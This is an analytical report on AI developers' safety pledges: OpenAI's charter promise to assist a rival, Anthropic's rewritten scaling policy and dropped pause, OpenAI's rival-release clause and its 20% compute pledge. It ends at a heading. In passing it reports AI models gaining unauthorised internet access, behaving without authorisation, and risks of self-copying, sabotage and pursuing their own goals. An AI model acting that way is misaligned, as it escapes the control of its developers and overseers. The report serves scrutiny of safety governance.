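Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reports that the $6.6 billion investors put into OpenAI in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company converted to a structure with shares and no cap on profits. That December, OpenAI proposed a for-profit company that its nonprofit would no longer control.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the proposal did not mention the charter. After OpenAI revised its plan in May 2025, the coalition still listed the fate of the promise as unknown.

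The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the plan because they oversee charities. In October 2025, both agreed not to object, on conditions that included the charter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced that the new company would use the charter's principles to carry out its mission. The company would be a public benefit corporation (PBC), which must consider the public as well as its shareholders. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the company would publish the charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

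It is unclear how much this protects the clause. The California memorandum refers to the charter "as published" at a web address, which could mean the text there in October 2025 or whatever text OpenAI puts there later. OpenAI's nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to any of a list of actions, which includes a change of control or a change to the company's mission but not a change to the charter. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, which may or may not include an edit to the charter.

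Not For Private Gain argues that the promise would legally bind the new company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. That does not make it unenforceable. California could take OpenAI to court in San Francisco over a breach of the memorandum, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent. But the state would have to show that a company which had agreed to publish a set of principles, and to use them, was obliged to obey a particular sentence in them. A rival that wanted the promised help probably could not sue under the memorandum at all, because it is not a party to it. (Consumer-protection and securities law might give other people a way to challenge a broken promise.)

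Another condition may do more to support the clause, although that condition does not mention the clause. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI gave safety as its reason for the promise, so there is a good case that a decision to step aside is a safety issue. If so, the directors could not lawfully refuse because investors would lose money. OpenAI might reply that the condition covers only the safety of its own technology, and no court has settled the question.

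### Two sets of principles

On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that did not include the promise. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, listed democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This might involve slowing down for a while, but the wording implies that OpenAI would then continue its work.

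OpenAI's charter page still included the promise on 16 August 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn it since. Altman did not announce that his list replaced the charter. The Substack post *Their principles* was therefore premature in declaring the promise "gone".

Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain why this one was missing. In June, OpenAI (2026) introduced its public policy agenda by stating that the five April principles guide its work. The company has therefore agreed with two states to use one set of principles, but cites a newer set when it explains itself. According to Tech Brew, insiders told the New Yorker that the charter no longer guides the company's actions.

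OpenAI's latest statement on racing also omits the promise. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" in the meantime, and said they wanted many companies to succeed.

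In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would drop out of a dangerous race. It now proposes that everyone follow the same rules, which has the advantage that no one has to decide which company deserves to win. But a company can support shared limits without promising to do anything if its rivals refuse them, whereas the charter commits OpenAI to act alone.

### Has a rival already met the conditions?

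In March 2026, critics argued that OpenAI should now keep its promise to stop competing and assist a rival. They pointed out that Altman expected AGI soon and that rivals' models ranked above OpenAI's on public leaderboards.

Altman has encouraged this reading. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes him as "confident we know how to build AGI" and as predicting that AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term." The president's term runs until January 2029, which was 34 months away in March 2026. If "probably" meant a 60% chance spread evenly over those months, the chance of AGI within two years would have been about 42%, just short of the charter's example. The same forecast made in January 2027, when two years of the term remain, would put the chance at 60%.

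More importantly, Altman was predicting that somebody would build AGI, while the clause is about the chance that one particular rival will. Altman can think OpenAI knows how to build AGI without conceding that another company will build it first.

The leaderboards are weaker evidence. Some rank models by which answer people prefer, and others by test scores. Neither kind measures whether a system can do most economically valuable work on its own. They rank only the models that companies have submitted or released, so they can miss a stronger one still in training. Rankings are also relative, so they don't show how close the leading model is to AGI.

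OpenAI now favours another measure, *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options for what comes next. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, and has published its own scores over time. If rivals published theirs on the same text, outsiders could see who was ahead on this measure. They still would not know what score corresponds to AGI, and a model that predicts text well may be bad at finishing a month's work unsupervised.

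Whether a rival is value-aligned is harder to test. In outside assessments, Anthropic has scored slightly better on safety than OpenAI, but all the leading developers scored poorly. Anthropic probably has a good claim to qualify if a rival need only be as careful as OpenAI, but perhaps no developer would qualify under an absolute standard of safety. OpenAI's founders also had strong views about who should not build AGI, and people who start a company to beat a rival are unlikely to find that rival value-aligned later. *An Open Letter* quotes an early exchange in which the idea of a new AI project began with the thought that "someone other than Google" should build AI first.

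The condition also fails when several companies are equally close to building AGI. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone will build AGI within two years, and three developers are equally likely to be first. Each then has a 30% chance of being first. None has a better-than-even chance, so OpenAI could keep racing even though AGI was very likely and the competition was close.

"Success" might instead mean building AGI at all, even if not first. Then each of the three might have a 70% chance, and both of OpenAI's rivals would pass the threshold at once. The charter has no rule for choosing between them. If OpenAI joined one, the two rivals would keep competing, perhaps with more resources on one side. OpenAI wrote the clause to prevent a race at the end of AGI development, but it works best when one developer is clearly ahead and there is little racing to prevent.

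So although the March argument does not show that the trigger has been met, it shows that OpenAI's leaders can talk as if AGI is very close without having to explain how the promise applies. OpenAI could deal with this by publishing its estimate of each rival's chances, or just its reasons for thinking that no rival qualifies.

### Why OpenAI has never acted on it

OpenAI itself decides whether it has to stop competing. The nonprofit is supposed to hold the company to its mission, but largely the same people run both. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published in October 2026, found that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. The other two were Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined in September.

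Even a fully separate nonprofit would have a lot to lose. When the restructuring closed, it held about 26% of the company, worth some $130 billion. It will also receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the nonprofit to favour speed over caution. The shares also give the nonprofit a reason not to let OpenAI step aside, since they would presumably lose much of their value if the company stopped competing. The nonprofit could sincerely argue that it needs the money for its charitable work.

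Some directors also have personal interests. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. If OpenAI no longer needed to train larger models, it would presumably need fewer chips.

The other shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, so directors who voted to stop competing would have some protection, at least at first. The investors of 2019 had given up the right to object if following the charter lost them money. People who invested after the restructuring bought ordinary shares with no cap on profits, and may have paid little attention to the charter's 2018 promise.

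The promise also depends on a rival accepting the help, and none appears to have agreed on terms with OpenAI. A company that was about to win might not want a competitor's staff inside its laboratories, because it would have to protect its secrets and perhaps take on OpenAI's debts and lawsuits. Anthropic would be an obvious candidate, but according to Tech Brew, Amodei wrote in his private notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," so he and Altman would start negotiating with very little trust.

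Even if OpenAI stopped competing, Microsoft might be able to continue developing OpenAI's technology. For years, under a provision separate from the charter's promise, Microsoft was due to lose its commercial rights to that technology once AGI was achieved. Willison (2026) traced the provision's history and found that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

Antitrust law is another obstacle. A company can leave a market on its own, but in the United States, an agreement between competitors that one of them will leave is usually illegal, and the government can challenge a merger that would substantially reduce competition. Under the charter, OpenAI would make such an agreement with the company most likely to dominate the industry. A good motive may not make the agreement legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because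 cheap engineering would be dangerous. OpenAI and its rival would need either permission from the authorities or a form of assistance that left both in business, and the second option would fall short of the promise.

OpenAI would also face all of these obstacles just when a rival was close to winning and stepping aside would cost it the most.

### What the promise may have achieved anyway

Even without being invoked, the promise seems to have mattered to at least one important employee, since Amodei made it his main safety demand in 2019. It gave researchers who worried about a race a reason to believe that OpenAI would put safety ahead of winning. Employees had good reason to notice it, because they had to sign paperwork that put the charter ahead of the value of their own shares. Nobody has measured how many people joined or stayed because of the promise. If some did, it also helped OpenAI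 compete by attracting or keeping talent that might have gone elsewhere.

The clause also affects what OpenAI's mission means. Under the charter, OpenAI fulfills its mission if its work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI. Without that, a director could easily assume that whatever is good for OpenAI's business is good for the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that the mission might sometimes require OpenAI not to compete. This reading matters more now that OpenAI has removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, a change Mint describes.

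The best evidence that the promise had an effect comes from the negotiations over OpenAI's restructuring. Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office, who told the Financial Times that the charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". Because OpenAI had already published the charter, the attorneys general could demand that the company keep it. Otherwise they would have had to draft something similar, and OpenAI would probably have resisted a new duty to help its competitors.

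OpenAI may not have given up much. It agreed to keep a document it already had, and in return it could go ahead with a restructuring it badly wanted. In all these cases, OpenAI benefited from making the promise, or at least lost little by it, and it has not yet had to stop competing or assist a rival. The promise may still be sincere, since a company that fully intended to step aside would have the same record so far if it believed that no rival had yet met the conditions.

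### What a workable version would need

OpenAI could make the promise much easier to apply without making it any more generous. The figures below are only illustrations.

| Part of the promise | In the charter | A workable version |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to AGI | "Close", with one example | An outside panel's median forecast is above 50% for two quarters in a row |
| Who is ahead | Not addressed | Both companies' best systems, including unreleased ones, take the same tests of paid work |
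| Value alignment | Not defined | A list of safeguards that the rival must have in place |
| Companies level | Not addressed | A joint project, or a shared limit on further training |
| Stopping | Not defined | No training of more capable models; existing products stay on sale |
| Assisting | Case-by-case agreements | A standing agreement on staff, computers and profits |
| Changing the promise | Not addressed | Public notice, and approval by directors with no stake in the company |

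The charter already relies on a probability, so somebody has to estimate it, even though experts disagree widely about AGI. A panel that publishes its reasoning is better than a chief executive who does not. The tests of paid work would be a check on the panel's estimates. Perplexity could be another input if every company measured it on the same text.

The panel would need inside access to at least two companies, because the most advanced systems may be unreleased. Such access has become more plausible. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside. The arrangements include procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing a cooling-off period. METR has also discussed a pilot with Anthropic. An assessor with access to both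 companies could compare them, although each would want a guarantee that its secrets would not reach the other.

These assessors are not responsible for deciding who is ahead, and OpenAI would have to give up some control to let them do so. Its record here is not very encouraging. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the November proposal for shared limits does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The charter's promise has had nearly the same gaps since 2018.

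The standing agreement would be the hardest part, and OpenAI would have to negotiate it while the companies were still unsure who would win. A share of the eventual profits would give investors a reason to consent in advance and waive any veto they hold. The companies could use the US Department of Justice's procedure for asking in advance whether it would challenge the arrangement. If the department said it would not, they could at least start with the parts that don't require anyone to leave the market, such as sharing safety research and lending staff to work on a rival's safeguards.

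## Safety policies rewritten while rivals advanced

Safety frameworks get regular use, unlike OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival. Staff apply the frameworks to new models, and executives revise them. Anthropic published nine versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and July 2026. The old versions are still online, so readers can compare them to see what the company dropped, what it added and when.

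### Reading two versions side by side

A useful comparison records the old wording, the new wording, the date, the company's reason, and where the company stood against its rivals. These details help us choose between three explanations for a change. If competition caused it, the company's reason should depend on what rivals do, and the old rule should have been about to constrain the company. If new evidence about risk caused it, test results or studies should have come first, and such evidence should sometimes have led to stricter rules. If the old rule was unworkable, staff should have tried to follow it and failed, and the new rule should be about as demanding but workable.

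A company's own summary of its policy changes can omit important ones. In October 2024, Anthropic greatly widened the conditions under which a rival's conduct could justify weaker safeguards. Its changelog for that version describes eleven notable changes but omits this one. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* included the new clause because it set the old and new texts side by side. On its updates page, Anthropic (2026) offers marked-up copies for several minor revisions, but not for the two major rewrites.

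The date of a revision can also wrongly suggest that a rival's release prompted it. Some rival releases a strong model almost every month, so nearly any revision will closely follow a release. A more informative test is whether the old rule was about to restrict what the company could do.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled its policy loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories follow when handling dangerous germs. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which match dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they require. Its best model at the time, Claude 2, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

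The central promise was to pause training or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures. If a model in training triggered a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, staff would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious, and if so, write a better one. If the model really was close to the next level, they would not resume training until the safeguards against theft and escape were in place. If it had already passed that level, staff would lock down the weights and executives would consider deleting them.

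Anthropic had evidently thought about what a pause would cost, since it promised to manage its "plans and finances" to support one. In a footnote, it also said it would not move a model to a lower safety level just because other companies' models were equally dangerous, since that could start a "race to the bottom".

The policy had an exit clause. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

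### How the promise changed before 2026

| Date | Old wording | New wording | Anthropic's reason | Competitive position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" | May lower safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones | None in the changelog | OpenAI had released its first reasoning model a month earlier |
| October 2024 | Test at least every three months | Test at least every six months | Frequent deadlines crowded out better tests | As above |
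| March 2025 | Define the next level's tests before training models at the current level | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups | Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro six days earlier |
| May 2025 | Security standard excludes "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks in question | Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 |
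| February 2026 | Pause whenever safeguards lag | Delay only with a significant lead, or if all relevant rivals are careful | A lone pause could make the world less safe | Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4.6 |

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But its exit clause was much wider. It now covered any leading developer that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, if this posed a serious risk to the world. The old clause had required a rival something like a rogue state. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would be small in such a case, which is close to the argument it had rejected in its 2023 footnote. To use the clause, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly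 in urging the US government to regulate.

Anthropic also weakened its promise to prepare for a pause. In 2023, it promised to manage its finances to support one. By May 2025, it promised only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders about the potential for such pauses", which costs much less than keeping money in reserve.

The change to the testing interval is the best example of a rule that proved unworkable. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late, and that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It then doubled the interval so that staff would not have to rush. A three-day delay is trivial, the company disclosed it voluntarily, and the reason would be just as good if Anthropic had no rivals. (A longer interval is of course also cheaper.)

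The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic's definition of a "sophisticated" insider covers anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights, so the revised standard no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal them. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, which does not require stealing the model. That argument is about risk and does not depend on rivals. But Anthropic first applied the standard later the same month, and a narrower standard is easier to meet on time. An internal security review from before the change would show whether the company could have met the old standard.

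### Version 3.0

Anthropic kept the pause promise through these revisions but ended it on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the promise with an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
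| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is level or ahead | No promise to delay |

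The last row covers the case that the other rows leave out, and it does not appear in the appendix. Competitive pressure is likely to be greatest in this case. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise.

Version 3.0 also changes what Anthropic must do when it is unsure. Under the previous version, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it and apply more safeguards. Under the new appendix, Anthropic promises to delay only when it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, which it admits it will often lack. Without that evidence, it promises to use its best judgement but does not commit to waiting.

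Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. In the previous version, Anthropic estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2 times as much computing, algorithms 2.8 times as efficient, and a threefold gain from improvements after training. Two years' growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

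The old policy also had a lower threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Above it, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had identified and mitigated the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold two weeks later.

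This looks like a company rewriting a rule before the rule could constrain it. In Anthropic's defence, it had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for each new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and had just published the one for Opus 4.6. So it was doing much of the work the rule would have required. But it had also exempted its next model from a requirement it might have triggered.

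Version 3.0 did not lower any safeguards already in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent comparison for the research centre GovAI, found that it weakened only promises about the future. For example, it turned Anthropic's unilateral promise to protect model weights from theft by hostile states into a recommendation for the whole industry. They also noted that the policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks without explanation.

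### Roadmaps and risk reports

Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for what it removed. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for the company's security, its safeguards and the behaviour of its models. For example, the company aims to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of trouble. The goals are not "hard commitments", but the company will publicly grade its progress and try not to weaken a goal just because it expects to miss it. By April 2026, it had reported reaching two goals, which were real steps but would not have delayed a model. It had started some ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

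Every three to six months, Anthropic must produce a Risk Report explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead anyway. The report covers publicly released models and internal models that pose significant extra risks. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that competitors' models are dangerous too, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with theirs in the report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. When this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, must approve the report.

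This could be valuable. Under the old exit clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk, but not publish a comparison with its competitors. A Risk Report gives critics reasoning they can challenge. But Anthropic writes the report, and must get an external review only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information an outside researcher would need. Williams and Freund concluded that the company would effectively be "grading its own homework".

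Anthropic issued four more versions of its policy by 8 July. Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by letting the Trust request an external review and approve the reviewer. Other changes weakened it. Version 3.0 had promised every employee with regular clearance an unredacted copy of each Risk Report, but the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* guarantees one to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic explained that it was growing and that some of the information was very sensitive.

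The July revision also narrowed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic would not consider it crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other sources of progress had slowed enough to keep the overall pace constant. There is a case for this, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But version 3.0 used the same measure to define a "highly capable" model, so the narrower threshold probably means the promises to delay will apply later, if ever.

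Anthropic also clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so. This adds little as a commitment because every company is free to pause, but employees can quote it when arguing for a pause.

### The argument over pausing alone

Anthropic's case for the rewrite rests on a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It would fall behind, lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and have less influence over policy. The world could end up less safe as a result. The company wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

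Critics reply that the pledge was made for exactly this case. A developer with no careless rivals loses little by pausing and hardly needs to bind itself in advance. The promise was valuable because it applied when pausing would hurt, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic had called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. The company can answer that the policy always had an exit clause. But the clause was in a footnote, and few readers would have expected it to outweigh the main promise. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic had failed to correct the impression that the pause was binding.

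Measuring each company's contribution separately can also understate the total risk. Suppose five companies can each release a model that would help terrorists, who need only one. In this invented example, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 10% if four companies release their models and 10.5% if all five do. Each company can truthfully say that its own release adds only half a percentage point if the other four release theirs. If all five reason this way, the public faces a 10.5% risk that would have been close to zero if they had all held back.

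Anthropic accepts that the total is what matters, which is why it wants regulation and has published recommendations for the whole industry. But it cannot make the other four stop, so the main disagreement is about whether a pause would change what anyone else does. Williams and Freund thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have galvanised action. Anthropic (2026) was more doubtful when it announced version 3.0. It had hoped in 2023 that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds proved too ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high either, and slower laboratory trials finish only after more powerful models have come out, so a company that pauses on such evidence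 may not convince anyone.

That is a serious objection to an indefinite pause but a weaker one to a short pause. Anthropic could instead have promised to pause for, say, sixty days and to publish the evidence at the start. A leading developer would probably survive a delay of that length, and would learn whether anyone else paused too.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exit clause, or dropped it openly. They preferred the last option because a company that relies on an exit clause has an incentive to argue that its contribution to the risk is small even when it isn't. They were also less worried than others about losing the promise because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. If many people shared that view, the promise did little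 to reassure rivals even before Anthropic dropped it.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic gave three reasons: ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that a single company might be unable to provide. As an example of the last, it cited a RAND report that found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

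That rule was partly unworkable. Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards for its higher levels, and it refused to define them so loosely that they would be easy to meet. But the old policy already required a pause if the safeguards were not ready, and a company can always comply with a rule to pause. Anthropic found pausing unacceptable because others would continue, so its argument about impossible safeguards depends on its argument about rivals.

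New evidence about risk explains less of the change. Anthropic had learned that the danger of its models was hard to measure, but it did not claim to have learned that they were safer than it had feared. Difficulty in measuring danger is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds but not an obvious reason to drop the pause.

Competition is the best explanation for Anthropic dropping its pause promise, although this was competition the company expected, not a rival that had already pulled ahead. Anthropic was at or near the front of the field in February 2026. The published texts are consistent with both a desire for revenue and a sincere belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, and they don't show which motive mattered more.

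The company's earlier record also counts in its favour. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards without being certain that its new model needed them, and it says the policy led it to build better filters against misuse. If so, the pledge changed what the company did. Anthropic also says it could adopt these safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. The policy therefore worked while the cost of compliance was manageable, and the company rewrote it before that cost became very high.

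Several internal documents would help separate the explanations:

- **Capability forecasts.** The 2023 policy required a forecast before each training run of how likely the model was to reach the next level. If the forecasts in late 2025 showed a model about to cross a threshold, that would suggest the company was avoiding a cost.
- **Dated drafts of version 3.0.** They would show whether the threshold for automating a junior researcher went before or after staff began to doubt that they could rule it out.
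- **Financial plans.** If Anthropic never set aside money for a pause, the promise was weak from the start.
- **Papers for the board and the Trust.** An estimate of the revenue or market share that a pause would cost would point to commercial pressure, and a comparison of risk with and without Anthropic at the frontier would support the company's account.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

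OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated the remaining risk "medium" or lower after safeguards. In announcing the new version, OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." Before doing so, it would:

1. rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed;
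2. publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
3. assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, because outsiders can check it. The third condition has the same weakness as Anthropic's reasoning about small contributions, since a second dangerous model may add little risk once the first is available. The fourth requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay stronger than its rival's, but they could be only slightly stronger. If safeguards could be scored out of ten, with OpenAI at eight and a careless rival at three, OpenAI could drop to four and still meet the condition. None of the four conditions requires OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves.

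Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. OpenAI promised to publicly acknowledge any adjustment made under it and does not seem to have announced one by early December 2026, which is some evidence that it has not made one. OpenAI has kept the framework, and described it as the "foundation" of its approach to severe risks when it published a separate document on legal requirements.

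Google DeepMind's exception for rivals' conduct is looser than OpenAI's. In its February 2025 framework, the company warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It could rely on this exception without announcing it, and no rival would have to release anything dangerous first. Meta's framework, from the same month, reserves its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome, so Meta's model might not qualify if a competitor's could already do the same. xAI has little need for an exit clause because its framework contains few binding commitments.

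OpenAI's position in April 2025 fits a competitive explanation. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks earlier, and OpenAI released its o3 model the day after the new framework. The Decoder noted recent reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. But we know of no rule that the clause helped o3 get past, and the clause probably took longer than three weeks to write. OpenAI cited no dangerous release by a rival and no failed attempt to apply the old rule, so neither new evidence nor an unworkable rule explains the change well. OpenAI seems to have been preparing for a situation in which keeping its safeguards would put it at a disadvantage.

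If OpenAI ever uses the clause, its assessment of the rival's system and its safeguards reports from before and after will help show why. An assessment finished before anyone set a launch date would suggest that the company was responding to a change in risk, while one written in the week of a delayed launch would look more like an excuse.

### OpenAI's 20% computing pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a Superalignment team to do the work, led by Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". According to press reports that month, based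 on accounts from about half a dozen people familiar with the team, its share never came close to 20%, and OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

When OpenAI dissolved the team, it said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. That summer, after US senators asked about the pledge, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. He presented this as OpenAI's pledge from the previous July, but the wording had changed in two important ways.

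The first change is to the total from which the 20% is taken. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and secures 1,000 by 2027, the original promise would commit 20 units, or 2% of the later total, whereas Altman's version, 20% of all its resources, would commit 200. The second change is to the purpose. "Safety efforts" could include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI would have to do anyway to sell it, so the company might meet the new target while devoting very little to the long-term problem.

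OpenAI also has a technical defence. The four-year deadline, counted from July 2023, does not pass until July 2027, and the company never promised to spend the computing power evenly. But it would be hard to argue that refusing the team's requests and disbanding it were part of a plan to deliver later.

Competition is a plausible cause, because chips were scarce and any that the team used were unavailable for products or for training the next model. But the team may instead have lost influence because of OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. OpenAI did not claim that the long-term risk had turned out to be smaller than it thought. The pledge was badly defined, and it might have been unworkable if a small research team had trouble using so many chips. The reported refusals count against that explanation, since the team was apparently asking for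 more than it got.

This would be the easiest of the three cases to settle, because companies keep detailed records of who uses their chips. An auditor would need the total number of chips OpenAI had secured as of July 2023, the chip-hours the team used, the team's requests and the reasons for refusing them, and a list of what OpenAI now counts as safety work. Competition would be the likely explanation if the refused chips mostly went to products or to training the next model, but not if they sat idle or went to other research on long-term safety.

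## Whether pledges caused the delays and withheld models of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI paused training runs and restricted or postponed new models, though both could have used the time to get ahead of their rivals. Anthropic delayed starting its next model by at least six weeks. So companies sometimes act cautiously despite competition. But they hold back for many reasons, and it is much harder to show that either company did so because of a pledge.

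The table lists the main episodes. The column on rules shows whether the company cited an existing policy that required the step. In *pre-training*, a model learns from a huge body of data. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a later stage, it attempts tasks and gets rewarded for good results.

| Date (2026) | Company | What it held back | Stated trigger | Rule invoked | Cost | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
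| February to June | Anthropic | The Mythos model | Danger of public access | None apparent | Part of a lead of several months | Narrowed the gap, by Amodei's account |
| Two weeks after the July break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | RL training on models meant for release | The break-in, and early signs about Astra | None apparent | Delays to research | Anthropic paused some of its own work in August |
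| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | As above | None apparent | As above | As above |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Astra work under weak controls, then Astra's advanced cyber features | Possible Critical capability | Preparedness Framework | Slower development, extra monitoring | Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations, riskier RL environments | Followed break-ins during its own tests | None apparent | Several weeks | OpenAI also had training on hold |
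| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model's unauthorised internet access | None apparent | "Real competitive cost" | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | None apparent | A missed launch | Google released four Gemini 4 models |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | Wish for better security and alignment | None apparent | At least six weeks | OpenAI proposed shared limits |
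| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Use of new frontier models to improve their successors | Risk of runaway self-improvement | None apparent | 14 days per model | No matching rule apparent |

### Astra and the Critical threshold

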